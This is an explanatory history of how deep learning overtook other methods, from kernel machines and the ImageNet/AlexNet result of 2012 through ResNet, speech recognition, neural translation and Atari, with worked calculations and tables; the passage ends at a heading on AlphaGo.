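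Parity is a better argument against kernel machines than against shallow networks, because one hidden layer of 32 threshold units can also compute it. The first unit turns on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on up to 32. The output adds their signals with weights that alternate between 1 and −1. Bengio and LeCun described a similar network, and also stated a theorem that an SVM with the popular Gaussian kernel, which scores two examples as similar only if they are close together, needs exponentially many terms to compute parity. Earlier work on logic circuits had shown that, for some other functions, removing even one layer can make the required size grow exponentially.

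None of this proved that recognising objects is a function of that kind, so Bengio and LeCun also looked at how images vary. A capital U shares more pixels with a capital O in the same place than with a copy of itself moved a few pixels sideways, so a kernel that compares pixels rates it as closer to the O. Storing a U in every position would handle shifts, but not variations in size, slant, stroke width and style. If ten stored examples are enough to cover one kind of variation, covering every combination of six independent kinds takes a million. A deep network can instead detect strokes in its early layers and combine them in later ones, reusing what it has learned about a stroke in many letters.

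Researchers using SVMs could get around this problem by designing better features or a better kernel. Bengio and LeCun, borrowing a term from Geoffrey Hinton, called this strategy "defeatism", but they conceded that it often brought quick results from small amounts of labelled data. They objected that someone had to repeat the work for every new task, which they thought would make the strategy a hopeless route to general AI.

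### How complete was the exile?

Cardon and colleagues write that from 1995 to 2007, conferences rejected papers on neural networks and institutions rarely supported the work. In their interviews, one researcher recalled that nobody at his laboratory wanted to eat with LeCun when he visited, and that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, kept rejecting his papers. Another said that SVM researchers always answered submissions with "they're not convex!"

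The study behind these stories draws on only three interviews, all with French researchers who took part in the revival of neural networks. The reviewers who rejected the papers might remember things differently. Even the researcher who recalled LeCun's visit said that a new ten-layer network worked no better than the one before it. LeCun said at the time that he didn't have enough data.

Simard and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2000 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) found that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those that mentioned SVMs did better. This correlation could reflect either prejudice or weaker papers. In 2007, after NIPS had refused their papers, supporters of deep networks organised their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel. Cardon and colleagues' account implies that LeCun gave his talk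 on convexity there, but MERLOT's *Who is Afraid of Non-Convex Loss Functions?*, a catalogue entry for the recording, places it at a NIPS workshop in Whistler. So even that year LeCun could criticise the NIPS community at one of its own events.

In the study's citation data, connectionism regained its lead in the mid-1990s. This seems to contradict its supporters' story of exile, in which their winter was beginning then, but the data and the story probably describe different groups of people. Cardon and colleagues counted 106,278 publications as connectionist and 65,522 as symbolic, and the connectionist total includes any publication that matches one of their search terms, whatever its subject. A paper by an engineer who used a small, standard network to predict the strength of concrete would count as much as one by Hinton. Neural networks could therefore spread as an everyday engineering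 tool while the researchers who wanted to make them deeper struggled to publish at the most prestigious conferences.

The comparison may also overstate connectionism's standing in the 1990s. The researchers collected the publications in February 2018, and their chart, which begins in 1935, seems to date works by when they were published rather than when they were cited. If so, citations of 1990s classics during the later boom raise connectionism's score for that decade.

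### CIFAR and layer-by-layer pretraining

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio led the small group that kept working on deep networks. According to Cardon and colleagues, the group's only support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), then called CIAR. "Only" is probably an exaggeration, since all three men had university posts, but the institute did bring them and their students together. In a talk there, LeCun (2006) argued that deep networks beat kernel machines at recognising handwriting, faces and objects. The next year, Bengio (2007) taught *Deep Architectures for Baby AI* at a five-day summer school, covering subjects including the weaknesses of shallow methods and ways to train deep ones.

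Training was the more urgent problem, since backpropagation from random weights often left deep networks stuck at poor solutions. In 2006 Hinton, Osindero and Teh published a way round this in *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets*. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, so that each layer learned to model the output of the layer below.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, explain the procedure. Suppose that weights wᵢⱼ connect input units xᵢ, such as pixels, to hidden units hⱼ, and that every unit is either on or off. Given an image, each hidden unit turns on with a probability that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs:

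P(hⱼ = 1) = sigmoid(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ)

The same weights then work in reverse. Given the hidden units, each input unit turns on with probability sigmoid(cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ), which produces a reconstruction of the image. Training changes each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = η(⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩sample)

Here η is a small step size, and the angle brackets show how often the two units are on together, for real images and for reconstructions. A weight rises if its units are on together more often for real images than for reconstructions. Once the reconstructions closely resemble the real images, the two terms roughly cancel and learning slows.

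The next layer then learns from the hidden units' outputs in the same way. After this pretraining, backpropagation adjusts the whole stack using labelled examples, starting from weights that already capture some of the structure of images. The pretraining can use unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect.

On MNIST, a network pretrained in this way had an error of 0.95%, according to LeCun's slides, compared with 1.4% for the SVM and about 1.5% for ordinary fully connected networks. Convolutional networks gained less from pretraining. When LeCun's group pretrained the first layer of one, its error fell from 0.7% to 0.6%, a difference of ten test images. Even without pretraining, it had a lower error than Hinton's pretrained network. The 2006 work gave researchers a reason to try deep networks again and became known as "deep learning", but pretraining was not essential to what followed,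 since the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 did not use it.

### Training on graphics processors

*Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) gives the two usual reasons for the return of convolutional networks: large labelled datasets and graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU is a chip with many small processors that work at the same time, originally to draw different parts of a picture. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other calculations. There was little demand at first, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009.

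Neural networks suited these chips because most of their training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can calculate many entries at once. But Raina and colleagues found that when they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the roughly 20 milliseconds required. The rest was spent moving numbers between the computer's memory and the graphics card. They solved this by keeping all the network's weights on the card and sending over the training images in large batches.

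Pretraining networks on a 240-core graphics card was 12 to 72 times faster than on a dual-core processor, with the greatest gains for large networks. Pretraining one layer with 45 million weights on a million examples took about 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on the dual-core processor. For a four-layer network with 100 million weights, training time fell from several weeks to about a day. Earlier networks of this type had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

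The experiments measured speed, so they didn't show that larger networks would be more accurate. But speed still mattered, because much of the skill in training networks came from trial and error, and a researcher whose training runs each took weeks could try only a few designs a year. Hinton's group also began training speech recognition networks on GPUs in 2009.

### The making of ImageNet

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who was hardly thinking about neural networks. She had helped build Caltech 101, a collection of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. After moving to Princeton in January 2007, she set out to build a collection covering nearly every kind of object people commonly encounter. According to Understanding AI, which draws on her memoir, a mentor warned her that she had "taken this idea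 way too far". Li later recalled that at the time "people did not believe in data".

Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for things that can be seen and counted. Her team used internet search engines to find candidate pictures for each noun, and people then checked whether each picture showed the object. Li had done this checking herself for Caltech 101. She planned to hire Princeton students to check the new collection, but calculated that the work would take them more than 18 years.

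Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to about two years. Li's team could hire as many workers as it needed at any time and paid three people to look at each image. The finished collection, ImageNet, had 14 million images, compared with 60,000 in MNIST's training set.

ImageNet attracted little attention at first. CVPR accepted the paper in 2009, but only as a poster. Li started an annual contest in 2010 to create more interest, using a smaller version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images.

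Even this smaller version was too large for a standard kernel machine, which compares every pair of training examples. MNIST has about 1.8 billion pairs, while the contest images have nearly a trillion. Backpropagation can work through the images a few at a time, so the computation for one pass grows only in proportion to the number of images. SVM researchers avoided the pairwise comparisons by using a linear SVM and putting more effort into hand-engineered features.

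This approach won the first two contests, and no team entered a deep neural network in either. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and Li thought the winner was only slightly better than existing systems. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and the winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most methods.

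## The ImageNet result of 2012 and how the network worked

In 2012 a deep neural network competed in the ImageNet contest for the first time. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the network, later known as AlexNet, under the team name SuperVision. Its error rate was about 40% lower than that of the best rival entry.

Hinton had been looking for a test that would persuade doubters. In 2011 Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher sceptical of neural networks, suggested PASCAL VOC, an older contest with 20 categories. Hinton thought its dataset was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet. The result was harder to dismiss because a sceptic had proposed the test.

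### The task and the losing entries

Each photograph in the contest had one correct label out of 1,000. According to Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012) in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the training set had 1,281,167 images, with 732 to 1,300 per category. The test used 100 new images per category.

A program could make five guesses about each image. Its top-5 error is the share of test images for which all five were wrong, and its top-1 error is the share for which the first was wrong. The extra guesses allow for imperfect labels, since a photograph may show several things but has only one label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that perfect labelling may not be feasible on this scale. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. The categories included 130 canines, many of them similar dog breeds.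 Averaged over all submissions, programs missed geysers 0.2% of the time and ladles 88% of the time.

In ImageNet's (2012) published results, all five losing teams in this task started from hand-engineered features. One example is the University of Oxford's entry. One of its designers, Andrea Vedaldi, had also worked on the cats-and-dogs system described earlier. The program took overlapping patches of several sizes from the picture. For each patch, it computed a SIFT descriptor and a summary of the colours, and added the patch's position.

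The program then computed a Fisher vector, a refinement of visual words. Besides counting the patches in each cluster of similar ones, it records their average difference from the cluster's centre and how widely they vary. With 1,024 clusters, this produced about 135,000 numbers for each of the two kinds of descriptor. Finally, 1,000 linear SVMs, one per category, scored the combined list of numbers, and the program guessed the five categories with the highest scores.

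ISI, a group at the University of Tokyo, came second with an error of 26.2%. It used four types of descriptor, and tuning their weights lowered its error by 0.8 percentage points. Oxford had 27.0%, and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA had 27.1%. The 2011 winner had reached about 26%. The organisers changed the test images and some of the categories every year, so the comparison is rough, but the established method seems to have made little progress in 2012.

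### Convolution and pooling

AlexNet took in raw pixel colours, with only the average over the training set subtracted. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network's eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional, and the last three are fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before.

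A convolutional layer consists of small filters. Each filter is a grid of weights that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. If a row of pixels has the brightness values 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9 and a filter has the weights −1 and 1, the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0, 9, 0, 0, 0. The filter responds only at the edge between dark and bright. It would respond the same way to that edge anywhere else in the row, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

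Pooling then shrinks the filter's output. Each pooling unit in AlexNet keeps the largest value in a 3×3 window, and the windows start two steps apart, so they overlap. In the example row, the two windows of three contain 0, 9, 0 and 0, 0, 0, so pooling gives 9, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the filter's output becomes 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, but pooling still gives 9, 0. A move to the right would change the result, so the pooled output stays the same for only some small shifts.

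AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and 3 colours deep. Each filter therefore has 363 weights, and the layer has 34,848. The filters move across the image four pixels at a time and each produces one output at each of 55×55 positions, which gives 290,400 outputs. (Krizhevsky and colleagues gave the image width as 224 pixels, but 55 positions across require 227.) If every output had its own 363 weights instead of sharing its filter's, this layer alone would need about 105 million, more than the whole network has.

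The other layers follow from the published dimensions in the same way:

| Layer | Weights, as filters or connections | Outputs | Number of weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 filters of 11×11×3 | 290,400 | 34,848 | 105 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 filters of 5×5×48 | 186,624 | 307,200 | 224 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 filters of 3×3×256 | 64,896 | 884,736 | 150 million |
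| Convolutional 4 | 384 filters of 3×3×192 | 64,896 | 663,552 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 filters of 3×3×192 | 43,264 | 442,368 | 75 million |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 37,748,736 | 38 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 17 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 4 million |

After the last pooling step, each of the 256 filters in the fifth layer has a 6×6 grid of outputs, giving the first fully connected layer 9,216 inputs. That layer holds about 37.7 million of the network's 61 million weights. The convolutional layers hold less than 4% of the weights but do about 92% of the multiplications, because they reuse each weight at many positions. They also matter for accuracy, since the top-1 error rose by about two points when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers.

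The last layer produces a score z for each of the 1,000 categories, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(category i) = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z₁₀₀₀)

Training increases the probability of the correct category by using backpropagation to adjust the weights in all eight layers, including the first filters. In the Oxford system, a misclassified ladle could change the weights of the SVMs but not the system's method of describing edges. AlexNet's first-layer filters started with random weights, and training turned them into detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour, similar to the measurements that vision researchers had designed by hand.

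### Making the training fast enough

Neural networks had traditionally used the sigmoid or tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Both flatten out for large inputs, which slows learning because backpropagation multiplies the error by the function's slope at every layer. When a unit's input is 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so only about a hundredth of the error gets through, and two such units in a row would leave about a ten-thousandth. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

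Krizhevsky and colleagues compared ReLU and tanh in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The ReLU version reached a training error of 25% in a sixth of the passes through the data that the tanh version needed. They noted that this advantage varies from network to network. If it had been the same for AlexNet, its five or six days of training would have taken about a month with tanh.

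Training for those five or six days ran on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games, and went through the training set roughly 90 times. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of each convolutional layer's filters on each card. To save time, the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. The third layer uses all 256 outputs of the second, but filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers use only the previous layer's outputs on their own card, which is why the table lists depths of 48 and 192. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mostly to colour, while those on the other were mostly insensitive to it.

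The network trained on two cards had a top-5 error 1.2 points lower than a one-card version with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The improvement came from the larger network, since splitting the same network over two cards would not in itself make it more accurate.

### Keeping the network from memorising

With 61 million weights, AlexNet could easily overfit by learning peculiarities of its training images that don't help with new ones. Each label, chosen from 1,000, conveys about 10 bits of information, so all the training labels together contain only about 13 million bits. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

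One was data augmentation, training on altered copies of the images, which had already helped with the MNIST digits. The team reduced every photograph to 256×256 pixels and trained on random 224×224 sections, half of them mirrored. They counted 32×32 positions and two orientations, or 2,048 versions of each image. These versions are very similar, so they help much less than 2,048 times as much new data would, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colour and intensity of the lighting, which lowered the top-1 error by more than a percentage point. The main processor prepared the altered images while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so the extra images added no training time.

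The other was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced that year. For each training example, every unit in the first two fully connected layers, which held most of the network's weights, had a 50% chance of being switched off. Because any unit could be off, the others couldn't depend on it to correct their mistakes, so each had to learn something useful in many combinations. During testing, the network kept all the units on and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

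### Why some sources give 16.4%

SuperVision's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with ISI's 26.2%. This is a difference of 10.9 points, or nearly 42% of ISI's error. On 100,000 test images, it means almost 11,000 fewer mistakes. Other accounts give the winning error as 16.4%, because the team submitted two sets of predictions, and neither came from a single network:

| System | Top-5 error |
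|---|---|
| One network, as described above | 18.2% |
| Average of five similar networks | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra layer, first trained on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
| Average of the five networks and two trained first on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

The entry with 16.4% error used only the training images that the organisers supplied. The one with 15.3% also trained on the full ImageNet collection of the time, using labels, unlike the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006. The official winning score is 15.3%, but 16.4% is better for comparing methods because it excludes the advantage of extra data. That error was 37% lower than ISI's. Even a single network would have won easily, with an error about 30% lower than ISI's.

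A third set of numbers comes from the 2010 contest, which the team used for most of its experiments because the test labels were public. AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0% on that contest's test set, while the best published result from other methods was 25.7%. The paper's abstract on the conference website gives AlexNet's error for the same contest as 18.9%, so the figure a writer cites depends on which version they consulted.

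SuperVision also won the second task, which required drawing a box around the object as well as naming it, with an error of 33.5% to Oxford's 50.0%. ISI used Fisher vectors to win the third task, identifying dog breeds, but ImageNet lists no SuperVision entry for it.

### How vision researchers reacted

The teams met at a workshop in Florence in October 2012, during the European Conference on Computer Vision. Yann LeCun called the result an unequivocal turning point in the history of the field. Deng and the other organisers were more restrained, listing convolutional networks in their slides as one of three promising techniques, alongside the methods that had won in 2010 and 2011. They also asked whether to hold the contest again in 2013, though probably not out of disappointment, since the slides that follow are about tasks, data collection and budget.

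In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of the paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected one of LeCun's papers on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They called the response to their own result "impressive" and estimated that vision researchers switched to deep networks over the next year or two. They had a stake in this account, but the next contest supports it. Many of the entries in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) are convolutional networks, and the Oxford group submitted a "Deep Fisher Network", a version of its old method with more layers.

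The older methods were still improving. In 2013, one team extended what it called the "traditional framework" and reached an error of 22.4%, clearly better than any hand-engineered entry of the year before and slightly better than some of the new convolutional networks. That was still six percentage points worse than AlexNet's 2012 result on the supplied data. A researcher who knew the older methods well could reasonably have kept working on them for another year, but would have had to explain how to close that gap.

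The losing systems also learned a great deal, so the prologue simplifies what happened when it presents the contest as a victory of learning over programming. The Xerox and INRIA team described each image with a million numbers, so its 1,000 linear SVMs had about a billion weights in total, some 16 times as many as AlexNet. But all of those weights were in the final step, and training did not change the hand-designed descriptors beneath it.

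### Was 2012 the turning point?

Nearly every component of AlexNet existed before the 2012 contest. LeCun trained convolutional networks with backpropagation in 1989, and Hinton and a colleague published work on ReLUs in 2010. Other researchers had already won contests with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards.

Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, have the strongest claim to priority. In 2011 they trained a deep convolutional network on a graphics card about 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Their networks won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012, including one on recognising traffic signs, and had an error rate below 0.3% on the MNIST digits. They trained several networks, or "columns", from different random weights and averaged the predictions, much as SuperVision did. Krizhevsky and colleagues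 cited this work and called their own two-card design "somewhat similar".

AlexNet was the first deep network trained on graphics cards to beat the established methods at recognising images on more than a million ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. IDSIA's networks had already beaten such methods on digits and traffic signs, which vary much less in appearance than everyday objects such as ladles. A sceptic in early 2012 could therefore accept all of IDSIA's results and still doubt that the method would work on everyday scenes.

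Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, argue for an earlier date. They studied how much computation researchers had used to train 123 notable systems since 1952, and needed a starting year for the deep learning era. In an appendix on the question, they place the switch somewhere between 2009 and 2012 and settle on 2010. Their reasons are that:

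- researchers had built networks as large as AlexNet before 2012, such as Raina and colleagues' network of 2009, and Cireşan's group had built networks with more hidden layers
- researchers were using graphics cards for neural networks by 2005 and for convolutional networks by 2006
- deep networks had already set records, in Cireşan's work on images and in a 2010 language model by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues
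- leading speech recognition laboratories had come to expect major advances from deep learning before AlexNet won.

The speech laboratories are the best evidence on this list because researchers across a whole field changed their minds without ImageNet. The large early networks are weaker evidence because Raina and colleagues measured training speed, not accuracy.

The data on computation do not show whether the deep learning era began in 2010 or 2012. The computation used for notable systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. But Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump between the two periods, and the later doubling time is nearly the same whether the new era starts in 2010 (5.6 months) or 2012 (5.7 months). They had only 19 systems from before 2010, and they describe the choice of year as open to reasonable debate.

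Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a turning point. By 2010 or 2011, deep networks trained on graphics cards could beat other methods on some tasks, and a few specialists knew it. Most computer vision researchers switched to deep networks only after the 2012 contest. The year is therefore a good date for the change in that one influential field, but not for the invention of the technique or for a change in AI as a whole.

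### What data, hardware and method each contributed

A network as large as AlexNet could hardly have done without a large dataset. Earlier datasets typically had tens of thousands of images, and even with 1.2 million, the team needed augmentation and dropout to limit overfitting. In 2017 Krizhevsky and colleagues called Fei-Fei Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". But a large dataset was not enough by itself, since the winners of the 2010 and 2011 contests had similar numbers of images and still had error rates of 28% and 26%. The data also cannot explain why AlexNet beat the other entries in 2012, because they all had access to the same training images.

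Hardware mattered mainly because it determined which experiments were practical. AlexNet trained for five or six days on graphics cards. If the cards gave the same speed-ups that Raina and colleagues had measured for a different type of network, that training would have taken between two months and more than a year on a dual-core processor, and the team trained many versions. But the cards were ordinary consumer products, and other researchers had trained SVMs on graphics cards by 2008. The losing teams also benefited from scale. The Xerox and INRIA team lowered its error from 33.4% to 27.1% by describing each image with a million numbers instead of 64,000.

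For the method, Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of the components separately:

| Component | Effect |
|---|---|
| ReLU instead of tanh | About six times faster training on a small network |
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | Top-5 error lower by 1.2 points |
| Scaling down a unit's output when neighbouring filters respond strongly | Top-5 error lower by 1.2 points |
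| Overlapping instead of separate pooling windows | Top-5 error lower by 0.3 points |
| Averaging predictions over ten sections of each test image | Top-5 error lower by 1.3 points |

The four reductions in error add up to 4.0 points. A single AlexNet beat ISI by 8.0 points, so without any of these improvements it might still have led by about 4. This estimate is rough, because the effects may overlap and the team measured them on the 2010 images. It suggests that no single improvement accounted for the win. Most of the remaining lead probably came from the older idea central to the design, training every layer together on the final task.

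That idea had been available since the 1980s, but there was too little data and computing power then to use it on photographs like these. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested the results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

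## How deep learning replaced other methods, field by field, 2009–2017

Deep networks began to beat the standard methods of speech recognition in 2009, three years before AlexNet. By 2016 they had also beaten the standard methods in machine translation and Go. In speech and Go, the networks replaced only part of an existing system, and in several other fields they did not replace the older methods.

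### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser of the 2000s combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model (HMM) represented each speech sound as a short chain of states, usually for its beginning, middle and end, and linked these chains into words. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, estimated how well each short slice of the recording, called a frame, fitted each state. The recogniser then searched for the words that best fitted all the frames.

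Researchers had tried replacing the GMM with neural networks more than 20 years earlier, but GMMs remained the standard choice until much more recently, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014). Research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM then each found that networks with several hidden layers could beat carefully tuned GMMs, and they reported this together in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012).

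The network took in several neighbouring frames, often 11, and gave a probability for each HMM state. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the audio given the state. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to

p(state | audio) / p(state)

Suppose the network gives a frame a 60% chance of being silence and a 30% chance of being the start of an *s*. If silence makes up 30% of all frames and the start of an *s* only 1%, dividing each chance by its overall frequency gives scores of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.3/0.01 = 30, so the HMM treats the *s* as the much better fit. The rest of the recogniser could stay unchanged.

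| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with GMM | Error with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 (far more for the GMM) | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The Bing figures count sentences with at least one mistake, while the others count wrong words. The gain on broadcast news was small, but on Switchboard a GMM system needed 2,000 hours of speech and several passes over each recording to match the neural network.

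Hinton and colleagues also showed where the Switchboard gain came from. A network with one hidden layer that took a single frame as input had an error of 29.4%, worse than the GMM. Adding five frames on either side reduced this to 25.7%. Using seven hidden layers with the same total number of weights reduced it to 19.6%. Layer-by-layer pretraining, which had revived interest in these networks, accounted for less than one percentage point.

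The groups still needed their older GMM systems to label the training data for the new networks by assigning each frame to a state. In the Bing experiments, labels from a more accurate GMM system produced a more accurate network. HMMs remained in use longer than GMMs. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) describes the leading recognisers of its time as HMMs with a deep network inside. Chawla and colleagues report that by 2022 almost all new systems used a single network to turn sound directly into text.

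### Vision and the problem of depth

Convolutional networks improved quickly after 2012. With ImageNet's supplied training data, the winning top-5 error fell from AlexNet's 16.4% to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Hand-engineered features lasted slightly longer in object detection, where a program has to find and box every object in a picture. The University of Amsterdam won that task in 2013 with an average precision of 22.6% (higher is better). It used hand-engineered colour descriptors, with a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. A convolutional network from Google reached 43.9% a year later, and Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that extra training data explained only a few points of the difference.

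The winning networks were also getting deeper, but simply adding layers eventually made them worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a 56-layer network made more mistakes than a 20-layer one, even on the images used for training, which rules out overfitting. On ImageNet, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the top-1 error from 27.9% to 28.5%. The deeper network could in principle match the shallower one by copying its layers and using the extra ones to pass their input on unchanged, but training evidently failed to find that solution.

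Their remedy, the residual connection, adds a block's input to its output:

y = F(x) + x

A residual block outputs y = F(x) + x, where F is whatever the block's two or three layers compute. If the best output for an input of 5 is also 5, ordinary layers have to learn weights that reproduce 5, while a residual block only needs weights of 0, which make F(x) = 0 and y = 5. If the best output is 5.2, the block has to learn only the 0.2. With the connections that add x, and no additional weights, the 34-layer network's error dropped to 25.0%.

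A common explanation is that the connections stop the error signal from fading on its way back through the layers. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that fading was the original problem, because their ordinary networks already used a technique to prevent it, but they did not settle on another cause.

The resulting network, ResNet, had up to 152 layers but needed fewer multiplications than a 16-layer network from 2014. A combination of six ResNets won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%. More layers did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a 1,202-layer ResNet classified its training images almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.9%, compared with 6.4% for one with 110 layers.

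In February 2015, ResNet's designers reported an error rate of 4.94% on this task with an earlier network, described in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). That was already below the human rate of 5.1%, though the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet with being the first system to beat it. The human figure came from one trained annotator who labelled 1,500 images. Many of the annotator's mistakes were about fine distinctions, such as those between 120 breeds of dog, or came from forgetting that a category existed. They warned in the paper that their result did not show that machines saw better than people in general. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

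ResNet also improved other vision systems. When its designers replaced the older network in an existing object detector with ResNet and changed nothing else, the detector's score on a standard benchmark rose from 21.2% to 27.2%. Researchers could therefore adopt better image features without redesigning the rest of a program.

### Words and translation

Many language programs treated each word as a separate symbol, so *cat* was no closer to *dog* than to *Tuesday*. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and his colleagues at Google released word2vec. It trained a simple network to predict words from their neighbours and represented each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. Words used in similar contexts ended up with similar vectors.

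The differences between word vectors also carried meaning, which surprised experts, as Chawla and colleagues recall. In a simplified version with two numbers, for royalty and sex, *king* is (1, 1), *man* is (0, 1) and *woman* is (0, −1). Then *king* − *man* + *woman* = (1, −1), which is *queen*. The numbers in real vectors have no such labels. The example also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the usual test excludes the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often *king* itself.

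Translation was a harder test for deep learning. Statistical systems had replaced hand-written rules there too during the 2000s. A phrase-based system split a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in a huge table compiled from translated documents, and chose the combination and order that read best. Engineers built and tuned each part separately.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) replaced the whole translation process with two connected networks. One read the source sentence a word at a time and compressed it into a single vector. The other produced the translation from that vector, also a word at a time. On English to French, five such systems together scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A phrase-based system scored 33.3. The networks did better,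 at 36.5, when used to choose among the phrase-based system's suggestions, but the best existing system still scored higher, at 37.0.

One weakness was that a fixed vector had to hold a sentence of any length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector h for every source word instead. Before writing each new word, the network computed a weighted average of them:

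c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The weights α add up to 1, and the network learns to put most of the weight on the source words that matter for the next word of the translation. This mechanism, called attention, later became the basis of the transformer.

Google began to switch its public translation service, used by hundreds of millions of people, to neural networks in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. The new system had attention and, between its stacked layers, residual connections. Google announced that the system had reduced errors by 60% on average. For Chinese to English, this meant that it had closed 60% of the gap in ratings between the old phrase-based system and human translators. On a scale from 0 to 6, bilingual raters gave translations of isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites an average of 3.69 for the phrase-based system, 4.26 for the neural one and 4.64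 for human translators. This was still a larger improvement than phrase-based systems had made in years.

### Learning to play Atari

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. These programs had usually relied on hand-engineered descriptions of the situation, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. In 2013 the London company DeepMind showed that a convolutional network could learn to play Atari video games from only the screen's pixels and the score.

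The network estimates Q, the total future reward to expect from each possible joystick action. After each action, training moves the estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an action earns 1 point, the best next action has a Q of 10, and γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network had estimated 8, the error is 2.9, and backpropagation adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The program also stored past experience and trained on random samples of it, because successive frames are too similar for the network to learn much from them alone.

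*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) tested the agent on 49 games, using the same design and settings throughout but training a new network for each game. The agent beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of moves before scoring.

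### How AlphaGo combined networks with search

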